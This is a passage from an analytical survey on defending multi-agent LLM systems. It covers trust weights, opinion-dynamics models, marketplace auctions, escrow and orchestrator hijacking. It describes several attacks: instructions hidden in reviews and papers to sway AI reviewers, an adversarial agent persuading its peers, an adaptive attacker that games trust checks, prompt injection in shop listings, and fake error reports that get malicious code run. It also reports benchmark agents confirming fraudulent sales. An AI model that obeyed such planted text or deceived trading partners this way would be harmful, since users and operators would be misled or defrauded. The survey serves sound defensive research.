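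Summaries of reviews are also vulnerable to prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a shopping assistant that summarises customers' reviews, where a reviewer can plant an instruction to promote one product or discredit another. Each rating in an average of 50 counts for only 2%, but an instruction in one of 50 reviews can change how a model summarises the other 49, because the model reads them all together.

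The closest measurements come from scientific peer review, where some authors have hidden instructions in their papers for any model that reviews them. The results vary widely:

- *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) added an instruction to 1,441 papers. The average rating rose by about 0.35 to 7.21, while the topics of the listed strengths and weaknesses barely changed.
- *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites a rise from 5.34 to 7.99 in earlier research. In the paper's own test on Gemini, hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.
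- *Publish to Perish* (2025) found no clear effect from a simple instruction on two papers. The model rated them 8.7 and 8 on average, but it had rated them highly without the instruction too.
- *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) moved ratings up or down on some models and failed on others.

Part of the variation comes from how high a model's ratings already are. A model that gives nearly everything an 8 can't be pushed much higher, although its ratings are of little use anyway. The wording of the hidden text also matters. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes an attacker that revises the text against a stand-in reviewer until that reviewer gives full marks, which works more reliably than a fixed instruction.

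Even the 0.35 rise could decide which candidate gets a job if the top ratings are nearly equal. It would also be hard to spot, since the written review hardly changes.

When a rating depends on checkable facts, an operator can compute it with ordinary code instead of a model, for example by checking whether a hotel confirmed the right dates at the agreed price. For matters of taste, a separate model call can turn each review into a number without access to the others, and code can then average the numbers. With 50 reviews, an injected review would then affect only 2% of the score, though someone with 50 Sybil identities could still write all of them.

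## Trust weights among agents that exchange messages

Separate model calls stop one reviewer's text from affecting how a model reads the others. Many multi-agent systems instead give several agents the same question, show each agent the others' answers, and ask all of them to reconsider. Agents can catch each other's mistakes this way, but one agent that argues well for a wrong answer can also persuade the rest.

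Trust weights can limit such an agent's influence. The system can base an agent's starting weight on its long-term reputation, then change the weight between jobs or messages.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of how people in a group influence each other's opinions. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply it to language models. If *b<sub>i</sub>(t)* is agent *i*'s belief after round *t*, its next belief is

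$$b_i(t+1)=\gamma_i s_i+(1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t)+(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t)\Big]$$

*s<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s initial belief, before it reads any messages. The stubbornness γ<sub>i</sub> sets how strongly the agent returns to that belief, and the memory α<sub>i</sub> sets how much of its latest belief it keeps. The influence weight *w<sub>ij</sub>* is how much agent *j*'s message counts for agent *i*. Each agent's weights add up to 1.

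Suppose five agents discuss whether a Lisbon hotel listing is genuine before the travel assistant pays a deposit. The listing is fake. Four honest agents start with a probability of 0 that it is genuine, and they have a stubbornness of 0.2 and no memory. The fifth agent is an attacker that reports a probability of 1 in every round.

If each honest agent counts its four peers equally, the attacker gets a weight of 0.25 and the other three honest agents share 0.75. The honest agents all hold the same belief *h*, which stops changing when

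$$h=0.8\,(0.25\times 1+0.75\,h)$$

The solution is *h* = 0.5, so they end up undecided about a listing they had all recognised as fake. Their belief rises to 0.20 after one round, 0.32 after two and 0.39 after three. If each instead gives the attacker a weight of 0.05, the equation becomes *h* = 0.8 (0.05 + 0.95*h*), and their belief settles at about 0.17.

For any stubbornness γ and attacker weight *w*, the result without memory is

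$$h=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,w}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,w}$$

If honest agents have no stubbornness (γ = 0), *h* is 1 for any positive *w*, so they end up fully agreeing with the attacker, however little they trust it. A low weight only delays this. If they have some stubbornness, a low weight also limits the final damage.

Raising the honest agents' stubbornness to 0.5 would lower *h* from 0.5 to 0.2 at equal weights, but stubborn agents also learn less from peers who are right. Adding honest agents also helps, but it would take 20 honest agents instead of four to cut the attacker's share at equal weights to 0.05.

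### One attacker in six models

Abedini and colleagues ran ten-round discussions among four to eight agents, one of them an attacker. All the agents in a discussion used the same model: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B or Ministral-3-14B. The agents answered 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and 100 about which tool suits a request. The attacker had instructions to defend a random wrong answer as its own opinion.

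In one run on Gemini 3 Flash, a user wanted to send a text message. All five honest agents first chose a tool called SMS_v2. The attacker argued that this name was a distraction and that the right tool was petFood. Every honest agent had switched to petFood by the second round of replies. The attacker only argued for an answer and didn't need prompt injection.

The attack's success depended heavily on the attacker's position in the network. In a star network, a central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others (the leaves), which don't message each other. In a complete network, all agents exchange messages with each other. The table compares the five-agent example, calculated for each position with equal weights, to the six-agent experiments. Attack success here is the share of honest agents that the attacker moved from a right answer to a wrong one, averaged over all models.

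| Attacker's position | Honest agents' average final belief (example) | Attack success (experiments) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hub of a star | 0.80 | 65% |
| Complete network | 0.50 | 33% |
| Leaf of a star | 0.33 | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, but the order is the same. A leaf that reads only the hub can't weigh the hub's message against anyone else's, and normalised trust weights don't help because its only neighbour always gets a weight of 1. The hub is often an orchestrator. If the attacker took over one of the six agents at random, though, the star's average would be about 31%, close to that of the complete network.

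Larger groups generally resisted better, but they couldn't fully overcome a hub attacker's advantage. Telling honest agents to be less agreeable cut a hub attacker's success on most models, but it made attacks more successful on GPT-5 mini in complete networks. On the two sets of questions, the attacker there succeeded 2–3% of the time against highly agreeable agents, but 9% and 28% of the time against moderately agreeable ones. Agreeable agents may have followed the honest majority, a behavior the Friedkin-Johnsen model doesn't predict.

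### How well the model fits

The agents in these experiments wrote ordinary messages and reported a probability for each answer. They didn't use the equation themselves; Abedini and colleagues fitted it to those probabilities afterwards. It explained 85–98% of the variation (R² of 0.85–0.98), depending on the model. When they fitted it to the earlier rounds and predicted the last three, R² was 0.77–0.97. The last rounds are easier to predict because beliefs usually settle within ten rounds.

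*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) uses a harder test, predicting how much beliefs change from one round to the next. Three agents in a ring diagnosed diseases from symptoms, and each read only one neighbour's answer. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-20b. The Friedkin-Johnsen model's R² was 0.30–0.37 on the runs used for fitting and only 0.04–0.12 on new ones.

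Pokharel and Dantu also found that in many runs, especially on Llama, the probability of the correct diagnosis rose above every agent's starting value. The belief-averaging model rules this out, because an average can't exceed the highest starting value. They explain the rise with a hidden anchor, an unstated belief that pulls on an agent throughout the discussion. Adding anchors to the model raised R² on new Llama runs from 0.04 to 0.44, but on gpt-oss-20b it made predictions worse than a simple average.

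*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) instead adds a constant bias to the equation. Such biases can matter even without an attacker. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models each distorted the strength of beliefs differently as agents passed them on. Easily persuaded groups amplified the distortion and reached a confident, wrong consensus, while agents anchored to their initial beliefs stayed much closer to the expected result.

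The Friedkin-Johnsen model is therefore useful for comparing network shapes and defences, but its 0.17 isn't a guaranteed limit on an attacker's influence.

### Trust earned on questions with known answers

To lower an attacker's weight, the system has to find out which agent deserves less trust. Abedini and colleagues let the system's owner include questions whose answers it knows. The owner looks only at each agent's first answer, before the agent has read any others, and compares three ways to turn the results into weights:

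- *Warm-up* asks ten questions in advance, squares each agent's share of correct answers, and then freezes the weight. An agent with 80% correct gets 0.64.
- *Sparse updates* start everyone at 0.5 and adjust the weights on a random 20% of the real questions.
- The combined version sets weights in a warm-up and then keeps adjusting them on a random 20% of questions.

They tested these against the ordinary attacker and an adaptive one that knows when the warm-up takes place and answers correctly until it ends. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

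| Attacker and defence | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Ordinary, sparse updates | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Ordinary, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Adaptive, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Adaptive, combined | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

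A trust score frozen after warm-up was much worse than no defence when the attacker had prepared for it. On GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker's success rate rose from 9% to 95% because the system told honest agents to follow the attacker. The combined defence reversed much of this harm, but on three of the five models the attacker still did better than with no trust weights.

The update rule helps explain why. It smooths each correction to avoid overreacting to a single mistake:

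$$\tilde e\leftarrow 0.8\,\tilde e+0.2\,(c-W),\qquad W\leftarrow W+0.4\,\tilde e$$

*W* is the agent's weight, *c* is 1 for a correct first answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *ẽ* is the smoothed error. If an attacker leaves the warm-up with a weight of 1 and then always answers wrongly, its weight falls to 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.42 over the next four checked questions. With one question in five checked, this decline takes about 20 questions. Faster updates would shorten this period but would also lower honest agents' weights more for an occasional error.

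The attacker in these tests gave wrong first answers after the warm-up, so the checks could detect it. Since the owner checks only first answers, an attacker that answers correctly at first and changes its position during the discussion could keep its weight. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might also target only decisions that the test questions don't cover.

### Trust without an answer key

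The known answers in these experiments come from benchmarks, but the operator of a live system has to prepare its own, much like the hidden test tasks a client can use before hiring an agent. For the hotel listing, the operator could mix in old listings it has already investigated.

If there are no known answers, the system needs a substitute for them. In *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, Gou and Liu (2026) update trust in an agent using a verifier's score for the agent's reasoning (*V*) and the agent's agreement with the majority (*A*).

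$$T\leftarrow\lambda T+(1-\lambda)\big(\rho V+(1-\rho)A\big)$$

The constants λ and ρ set how much weight past trust and the verifier receive. The verifier can run code, check a calculation or look for supporting evidence. When none of these is possible, another language model judges the reasoning, and it has to read text that the attacker may have written.

Agreement with the majority is risky evidence when an attacker can change the majority's answer. Suppose ρ is 0.5, so that the verifier's score and agreement with the majority count equally, and the attacker has won over most of the group. The verifier gives the attacker's reasoning 0.6 and that of the last honest dissenter 0.8. The attacker's new evidence is (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8, and the dissenter's is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. The system then shifts trust from the agent that is right to the one that is wrong. Gou and Liu designed the method to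 save communication costs. They tested its accuracy and cost on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, but did not test its resistance to attacks.

### A-Trust: judging a message by how a model reads it

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces A-Trust, which scores each message without using the sender's track record. When a language model processes text, its attention heads assign a weight to every earlier token. A-Trust runs the message through Llama-3.1-8B and records how much weight each of the 32 heads gives the message, averaged over the model's layers. Six simple classifiers use these 32 numbers to score factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and language quality. The classifiers were trained on more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message failed only one of the six criteria. If any score passes its threshold, the system blocks the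 message.

He and colleagues tested A-Trust against four kinds of attack on groups of four to six agents. It caught 77–90% of malicious messages, depending on the attack, task and network, and flagged 7–10% of messages when there was no attack. Asking a model to rate the same six qualities caught only 50–68%. The attention pattern seems to contain information that the model doesn't use when it rates a message. A-Trust was also faster, at 0.41 seconds per message compared with 11.7.

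In one test on physics questions in a complete network, an attack raised the group's error rate from 40% to 68%, and A-Trust reduced it to 48%. The defence also worked when the agents ran on GPT-4o and Llama still did the scoring.

The system was weakest at judging factual accuracy. At the chosen threshold, its classifier for factual errors wrongly flagged 33% of messages that had none, while the other five classifiers had false-positive rates of 2–10%. He et al. therefore send doubtful cases to Gemini 2.0 Flash with Google Search. To catch a fluent, relevant and consistent lie about a hotel listing, the system depends largely on that outside check, so it again needs some access to the truth.

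The system also keeps a record for each agent and removes any with violations in more than 80% of its last 20 jobs. In the tests, this removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, but those attackers misbehaved constantly. He et al. discuss attackers who adapt to A-Trust but do not test any. They argue that such an attacker would need access to the scoring system. The argument is weak if the scorer runs on a public model, because ToolHijacker succeeded with attacks developed on a substitute for the target system.

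### Confidence stated and confidence measured

A system can also weight messages by how confident the sender is. An agent can state its confidence, for instance as "95% certain", but that is as easy to fake as a quality score on an agent card. Even the beliefs in the Friedkin-Johnsen experiments are self-reported numbers.

A system can instead measure confidence while the agent writes. Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024), in *DebUnc*, describe two kinds of measurement. One generates several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree, which is expensive. The other uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. If *p(v)* is the probability of token *v*, the uncertainty at that point is the entropy

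$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is only 0.08.

*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) computes a confidence score for each message from the average of its highest entropies. The system then either blocks messages with low scores or labels each message with its score and tells the agents reading it to discount uncertain messages. Attackers can evade filters that look for unusual embeddings, so Zhang and colleagues test the confidence defence against attacks designed to evade those filters. The table shows the agent groups' accuracy on exam questions, averaged over three such attacks.

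| Model | No attack | Attack | Attack with confidence defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 38.8% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 68.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.4% | 64.5% | 71.9% |

The defence recovered roughly half to two-thirds of the lost accuracy on these small or older models. Unlike A-Trust, it needs no training examples, but it needs the token probabilities of the model that wrote the message, whereas A-Trust needs only the text and a model to read it. An operator has those probabilities for agents it runs itself, but an outside agent sends only text, perhaps with an unverified score from its owner. The operator could compute the text's perplexity with its own model, but perplexity scores caught only 43–65% of malicious messages in He and colleagues' tests.

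Measured confidence also becomes less useful for detecting attackers as a discussion goes on. Zhang and colleagues rated how well it separated attackers from honest agents, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without blocking, the rating fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.66 in the second and 0.55 in the third. Honest agents had begun repeating the attacker's points and writing uncertain, conflicted messages. Blocking low-confidence messages from the start kept the rating at 0.75 in the third round.

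The signal faded fastest where agents had many connections. It stayed useful until the third round in a chain, but only until the first in a complete network. By the end, 48% of attacks had succeeded in the complete network, compared with 18% in the chain. If a system waits to see how a discussion develops before it adjusts the weights, little of the signal may therefore remain.

### Weights in prompts and weights in code

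Abedini and colleagues' defence puts a numerical trust weight in front of each message. It prompts the receiving agent to rank its peers by this weight and follow the most trusted ones rather than the majority. The model need not give a message with a weight of 0.05 exactly one-twentieth of its attention. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) describes a group of agents in discussion as a weighted mix of their initial beliefs, where the agents themselves determine the weights.

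The warm-up results show that a model may follow a trust weight only loosely. The ordinary attacker always defended a wrong answer, so its weight should have been zero or close to it, but it still succeeded 21% of the time on Ministral. Some of that is ordinary drift, since about 13% of answers on this model went wrong without any attacker, but a weight of zero applied in code would have removed the rest. The adaptive attacker's 95% success rate on GPT-OSS-120B shows that a model can also follow a weight very closely when the weight is wrong.

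Yoffe and colleagues compared the two approaches using three copies of Mistral-7B, a small, old model. They gave the system perfect confidence scores, high for every correct answer and low for every wrong one, so that errors in the scores would not affect the comparison.

| How the system used perfect scores | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Not at all | 53% |
| Written in the prompt | 57% |
| Applied to attention on other agents' answers | 64% |
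| Applied to attention on all answers, including the reader's own | 67% |

In the last two rows, code changed the attention weights inside the model so that tokens from a confident agent counted for more. The same information raised accuracy by 4 percentage points as text and by up to 14 in code. With real entropy scores, accuracy was only 54–55% regardless of method, so a binding weight helps little if the score behind it is poor. Changing attention weights also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

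Trust weights are easier to apply in a final vote. Gou and Liu multiply each agent's trust by its confidence, add up the results for each answer, and choose the answer with the highest total. An attacker with a trust weight of 0.05 can add at most 0.05 to its answer's total. But this limits only the attacker's own vote. If its messages have persuaded three honest agents, they vote for its answer with their full weight.

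Code can protect a discussion by deciding which messages each agent receives. Gou and Liu's system delivers only the few highest-scoring messages to each agent. A message's score rises with the sender's trust, its confidence and its disagreement with the recipient, because a different view may reveal an error. Suppose the score is the sum of these three parts, with disagreement counted as 1 and agreement as 0. An attacker with a trust of 0.1 and a claimed confidence of 1 who disagrees with the recipient scores 2.1. An honest agent with a trust of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.7 who agrees with the recipient scores only 1.6, so the attacker's message ranks higher. Requiring a minimum level of trust before considering the other parts would prevent this.

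An attacker can also forge a prompt label by writing a false one into its own message. The system can remove anything resembling a label before delivery, but weighting votes in code avoids the problem because the count doesn't use labels in messages. Withholding a message works with any model and gives that message a weight of exactly zero, but it may discard a warning from the only honest agent that noticed the listing was fake.

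## Offers and bids in agent marketplaces

In a marketplace, agents compete for work by sending offers, whereas trust weights help a system combine messages from agents already working on the same question. If the travel assistant asks for a Lisbon hotel, each hotel agent replies with a price, a promise about the room and some sales text. The assistant's choice can also depend on which offer arrived first and where each one appears in a list.

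### Magentic Marketplace: the advantage of arriving first

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market that Microsoft built to study such choices. Assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents represent restaurants or contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives order proposals and pays for one. A purchase satisfies the customer only if it includes every item and amenity they asked for, so the customer's gain is

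$$U = V\times F - P$$

where *V* is twice the average price of the items, *F* is 1 if everything fits and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price paid. If the items cost $20 on average, a correct $20 order gains the customer $20. The same order from a restaurant without the required parking loses $20.

Assistants chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in some tests. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. Position in the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, but the small model Qwen3-4B picked the third one listed 57–67% of the time.

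Taking the first offer does the customer no harm when the offers are equally good, but an attacker can exploit this habit by sending a ready-made offer the moment a request arrives, while an honest hotel agent is still checking for free rooms. Bansal and colleagues also found that when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that longer lists led assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers.

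They also compared an honest business description with five manipulative ones. Three used ordinary persuasion: invented awards, invented popularity and warnings that rivals were unsafe. Two used prompt injection, either a plain command to choose the business or a fake emergency notice against its competitors. Injection often redirected every payment when the assistants ran on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B, and invented awards and popularity also swayed the last two. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the emergency notice had some effect on Gemini. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely but was among the models most inclined to take the first offer, so a business could still gain an advantage by responding quickly.

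### ACES: position, badges and wording

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES that shows eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product types, they generated 500 pages with random positions, badges, prices, ratings and review counts. They then estimated a utility *U<sub>j</sub>* for each product, such that the shopping agent picks product *j* with probability

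$$P(j)=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

Adding β to a product's utility multiplies its odds of being chosen by *e*<sup>β</sup>. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.897, which multiplies the odds by about 6.7. A product that Gemini would otherwise choose 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The badge raises these to 0.74, a probability of 43%. The table shows the effects of other changes to a product that also starts at 10%.

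| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left column, Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini the right two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Position effects persisted when the agents received a plain data list instead of a web page, and an instruction to ignore position made little difference. But they can change with a model update. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from preferring the bottom row to the top one between its preview and official release.

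Allouah and colleagues also had a model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but the most successful added 24 points.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures how much an added phrase is worth once prices differ, which a shift in market share doesn't show. The study gave models two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. On GPT-4o, six kinds of added sentence each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increases that offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Attacks with nearly the same success rate can therefore differ greatly in strength. A claim that experts recommended a pair of headphones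 offset a 19.8% higher price on GPT-4o but only 1.6% on Claude Sonnet, which still preferred the recommended product at equal prices but reacted more strongly to price.

### Newer buyers

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on 3,600 choices among real New York hotels, showing each set of options in more than one order. Five small, older models took the first-listed hotel 88–100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels' features, but their preferences differed widely. On the same two-hotel choices, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini chose rooms averaging $393. *PriceBench* presents all the options at once, so it doesn't show whether newer models still accept the first offer to arrive.

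Even strong models can choose by list position when the offers look alike. In *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), ten sellers of real data tools competed to be chosen by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Prices were equal, descriptions had at most 300 characters, and the list was reshuffled for each question. In every round, a seller agent could rewrite its tool's description to win more business. With four of the five models tested as sellers, buyers kept choosing suitable tools. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another's claims until the descriptions looked alike. The buyers then chose largely by list position, and the share of Amazon questions they could answer fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice.

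### What a second-price auction repairs

An auction can remove speed, position and sales text from the decision. Suppose three agents offer to arrange the Lisbon booking, which would cost them $6, $9 and $11 respectively. Each submits one sealed bid. A program gives the job to the lowest bidder and pays it the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their true costs, the first agent wins, receives $9 and makes a $3 profit.

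No agent can do better by misstating its cost. If the first agent bids $8, it still receives $9, and if it bids $10, it loses a profitable job. If the second agent bids $5 to win, it receives $6 for work that costs it $9. In general, an agent with cost *c* that bids *b* against a lowest rival bid of *m* earns

$$\text{profit}(b)=\begin{cases}m-c & \text{if } b<m\\ 0 & \text{if } b>m\end{cases}$$

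The agent's bid determines whether the agent wins but not how much it receives. The agent benefits from winning only when *m* is above *c*, and bidding *c* makes it win in exactly those cases.

Language models seem to respond well to rules that make honesty the best strategy. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested methods that pair participants by their stated preferences, rather than auctions. Methods with such rules worked even better with models than with people, and the models lied extensively when lying gave them an advantage.

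But an honest price doesn't indicate quality. Suppose a fourth agent books nothing and returns an invented confirmation number. The job costs it nothing, so it honestly bids $0, wins the auction and receives $6.

The auction could instead rank bids by expected benefit to the user. If a correct booking is worth $40, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and bids $9 scores 0.9 × 40 − 9 = 27, while the sham agent scores 0. The success rates must come from a trustworthy measurement, because otherwise the sham agent could claim 99% and score 39.6. Without such a measurement, buyers' own judgement may not protect them. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), where buyers couldn't judge what they needed, GPT-5.1 agents chose mostly by price, and sellers got away with widespread fraud.

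### False-name bids

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, showed that a bidder can sometimes gain by posing as several bidders. This doesn't work in the auction above, because a bid from the winner's second identity either changes nothing or becomes the second-lowest bid and reduces the winner's pay.

The problem arises when an auction covers several tasks together. Suppose the assistant needs both a flight and a hotel. The usual extension of the second-price rule, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, picks the cheapest combination of bids and pays each winner

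$$\text{payment}_i=C_{-i}-B_{-i}$$

where *C<sub>−i</sub>* is the cheapest total without bidder *i*, and *B<sub>−i</sub>* is the sum of the other winning bids.

An honest agency offers to book a flight and a hotel for $20. The same bookings would cost an attacker $30, so it can't profit under one name, because the auction would pay it at most $20. Instead, it registers a flight agent and a hotel agent, and each bids $0. Without the flight agent, the cheapest way to get both bookings would be the agency's $20 offer. The auction pays the flight agent that $20 minus the other winning bid, which is $0, so the flight agent receives $20. The hotel agent receives $20 by the same calculation. The user pays $40 for bookings the agency offered for $20, and the attacker makes a $10 profit.

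Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of this kind can both remove the incentive for false names and always choose the most efficient combination. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) covers the case where a buyer hires several agents for one job. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers a stronger attacker that withdraws some of its identities after seeing the result, which an agent could do by going offline.

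The assistant could remove this attack by holding a separate second-price auction for each booking. This would also help small specialists that sell only flights or only hotels. But an agency that can provide both for less as a package could no longer offer its discount, so the user might pay more.

### Fixed fields, a deadline and random order

A marketplace can reduce offers to fixed fields, such as price, dates, room type and cancellation terms. As with fixed-field agent cards, this leaves little room for commands or persuasion, but sellers can still enter false information, and an unusual strength may not fit any field. Position effects would also remain, since ACES found them in plain data lists too. In *Market Signal Injection* (2026), attackers altered the market information that pricing agents read. Deleting free-text commentary and restricting the prices the agents could set each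 gave some protection, but attackers who adapted to these defenses could still distort prices.

Fixed fields can help a small hotel that lacks a well-known name. In Kireyev's tests, 11 of the 23 models that responded to the hotels' features preferred all five major chains to an otherwise identical independent hotel, and seven still did after he accounted for neighbourhood. A form that omits the hotel's name would remove the chains' advantage.

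Fixed offers also leave less room for haggling, where the quality of a seller's model matters. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees, and the company then reran the markets with different models and instructions. An agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did, which suggests that a seller with a cheap model would be at a disadvantage when haggling.

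The marketplace can remove the advantage of speed by holding all offers until a deadline before showing them to the assistant. Ordinary code has to enforce this, because a model that sees an early offer may accept it. A one-minute wait barely inconveniences a traveller and gives a small hotel with slow software the same chance as a large one, while a half-second deadline would still exclude the small hotel. The wait also gives an attacker time to submit more offers, so the marketplace needs to limit the number of offers per provider.

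Once the offers are in, the program should shuffle them. No seller can then buy or engineer first place, and newcomers get it as often as anyone else. But shuffling doesn't improve the choice, as Tang and colleagues' buyers showed. If a model always takes the first entry, a provider with five of 15 offers wins a third of the jobs. The assistant can detect such a model by asking again with the order reversed. If the choice changes, code can pick the cheapest offer that meets the requirements.

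### Payment after verified delivery

The marketplace can hold the user's money in escrow and release it only after someone has checked the work. The sham agent that bid $0 would then earn nothing if the check catches it.

A buyer agent's confirmation may not be enough to verify a sale. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which a sale counts as complete when both agents confirm it. It tested five models as traders: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals ended as confirmed sales even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated. When the instructions told agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4% overall and was 55.5% for GPT-5.4. The sellers' average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33, mostly from items they had never held.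 Some agents also tried to confirm purchases before the scheduled delivery.

For a hotel, a program could instead look up the reservation in the hotel's own system and compare the dates and price. When the result is a matter of judgement, some payment systems let a separate evaluator agent decide whether to release the money. *SOK* warns that this evaluator is itself a target. For instance, if it reads the seller's report, the seller can plant an instruction there.

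Late payment hurts small sellers most. Suppose an agency pays a hotel $300 today for a stay in three months. A large agency can wait for its money, but a new one may run out of cash after a few bookings. The marketplace could release the hotel's $300 once the reservation is verified and hold back only the agency's fee until the guest has stayed.

### Deposits

A seller can also put up a deposit that it loses if it cheats. Let *g* be what it gains by cheating on one job, *p* the chance that a check catches it, and *D* the deposit. If the seller has already received its payment and keeps it, cheating doesn't pay when

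$$D>\frac{g}{p}$$

If the marketplace holds the payment in escrow and withholds it from a cheat it catches, the seller gains *g* only when it escapes, and the condition becomes

$$D>\frac{(1-p)\,g}{p}$$

Suppose a fake booking brings in $60 and checks catch one in four. The deposit must exceed $240 without escrow and $180 with it. If checks catch nine in ten, the necessary deposit with escrow falls to just under $7. Better checks therefore help a small seller more than any discount on the deposit.

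Deposits also make false names more expensive, because each identity needs its own. An attacker with ten identities would have to tie up $1,800 at $180 each, and the marketplace could keep the deposit of any winner that withdraws. But the attacker gets back the deposit for any identity that is never caught, so a rich attacker only loses the use of that money temporarily. In the VCG example, the attacker makes both bookings properly, so a deposit that depends on delivery wouldn't prevent the attack.

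An honest newcomer handling ten jobs at once would need the same $1,800. The marketplace can base each deposit on the job's value, so that new sellers can start with low-value jobs. It also needs a fair way to settle disputes, since a buyer could falsely report a failed booking to avoid paying, and a small seller may be unable to spare the deposit while it waits for a decision.

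## Orchestrators that assign tasks while reading untrusted text

Checks on cards, scores and bids protect the orchestrator's choice of agent. The orchestrator then reads the chosen agent's reply to decide what to assign next. Text in that reply can redirect the next task even when every description and score is accurate.

### From a web page to the next assignment

Suppose the travel assistant's orchestrator asks a research agent to read about a Lisbon hotel. One page contains a fake error report, according to which the hotel's details will open only after a certain program has run. The research agent includes the error in its summary. The orchestrator concludes that the job is unfinished and passes the program to an agent that can execute code. The orchestrator chose a suitable agent for each task, but it should not have created the second task.

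*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) calls such attacks control-flow hijacking, where control flow is the order in which a system takes its steps. The paper's attacks used false status and error reports against systems built with the AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT frameworks, running GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models, which newer models have replaced. The attacks succeeded even when the individual agents were not susceptible to ordinary prompt injection. A model trained to ignore commands on web pages may still treat a false error report as real, and an orchestrator has to act on genuine reports. In the worst cases, the attacker's code ran on the user's device.

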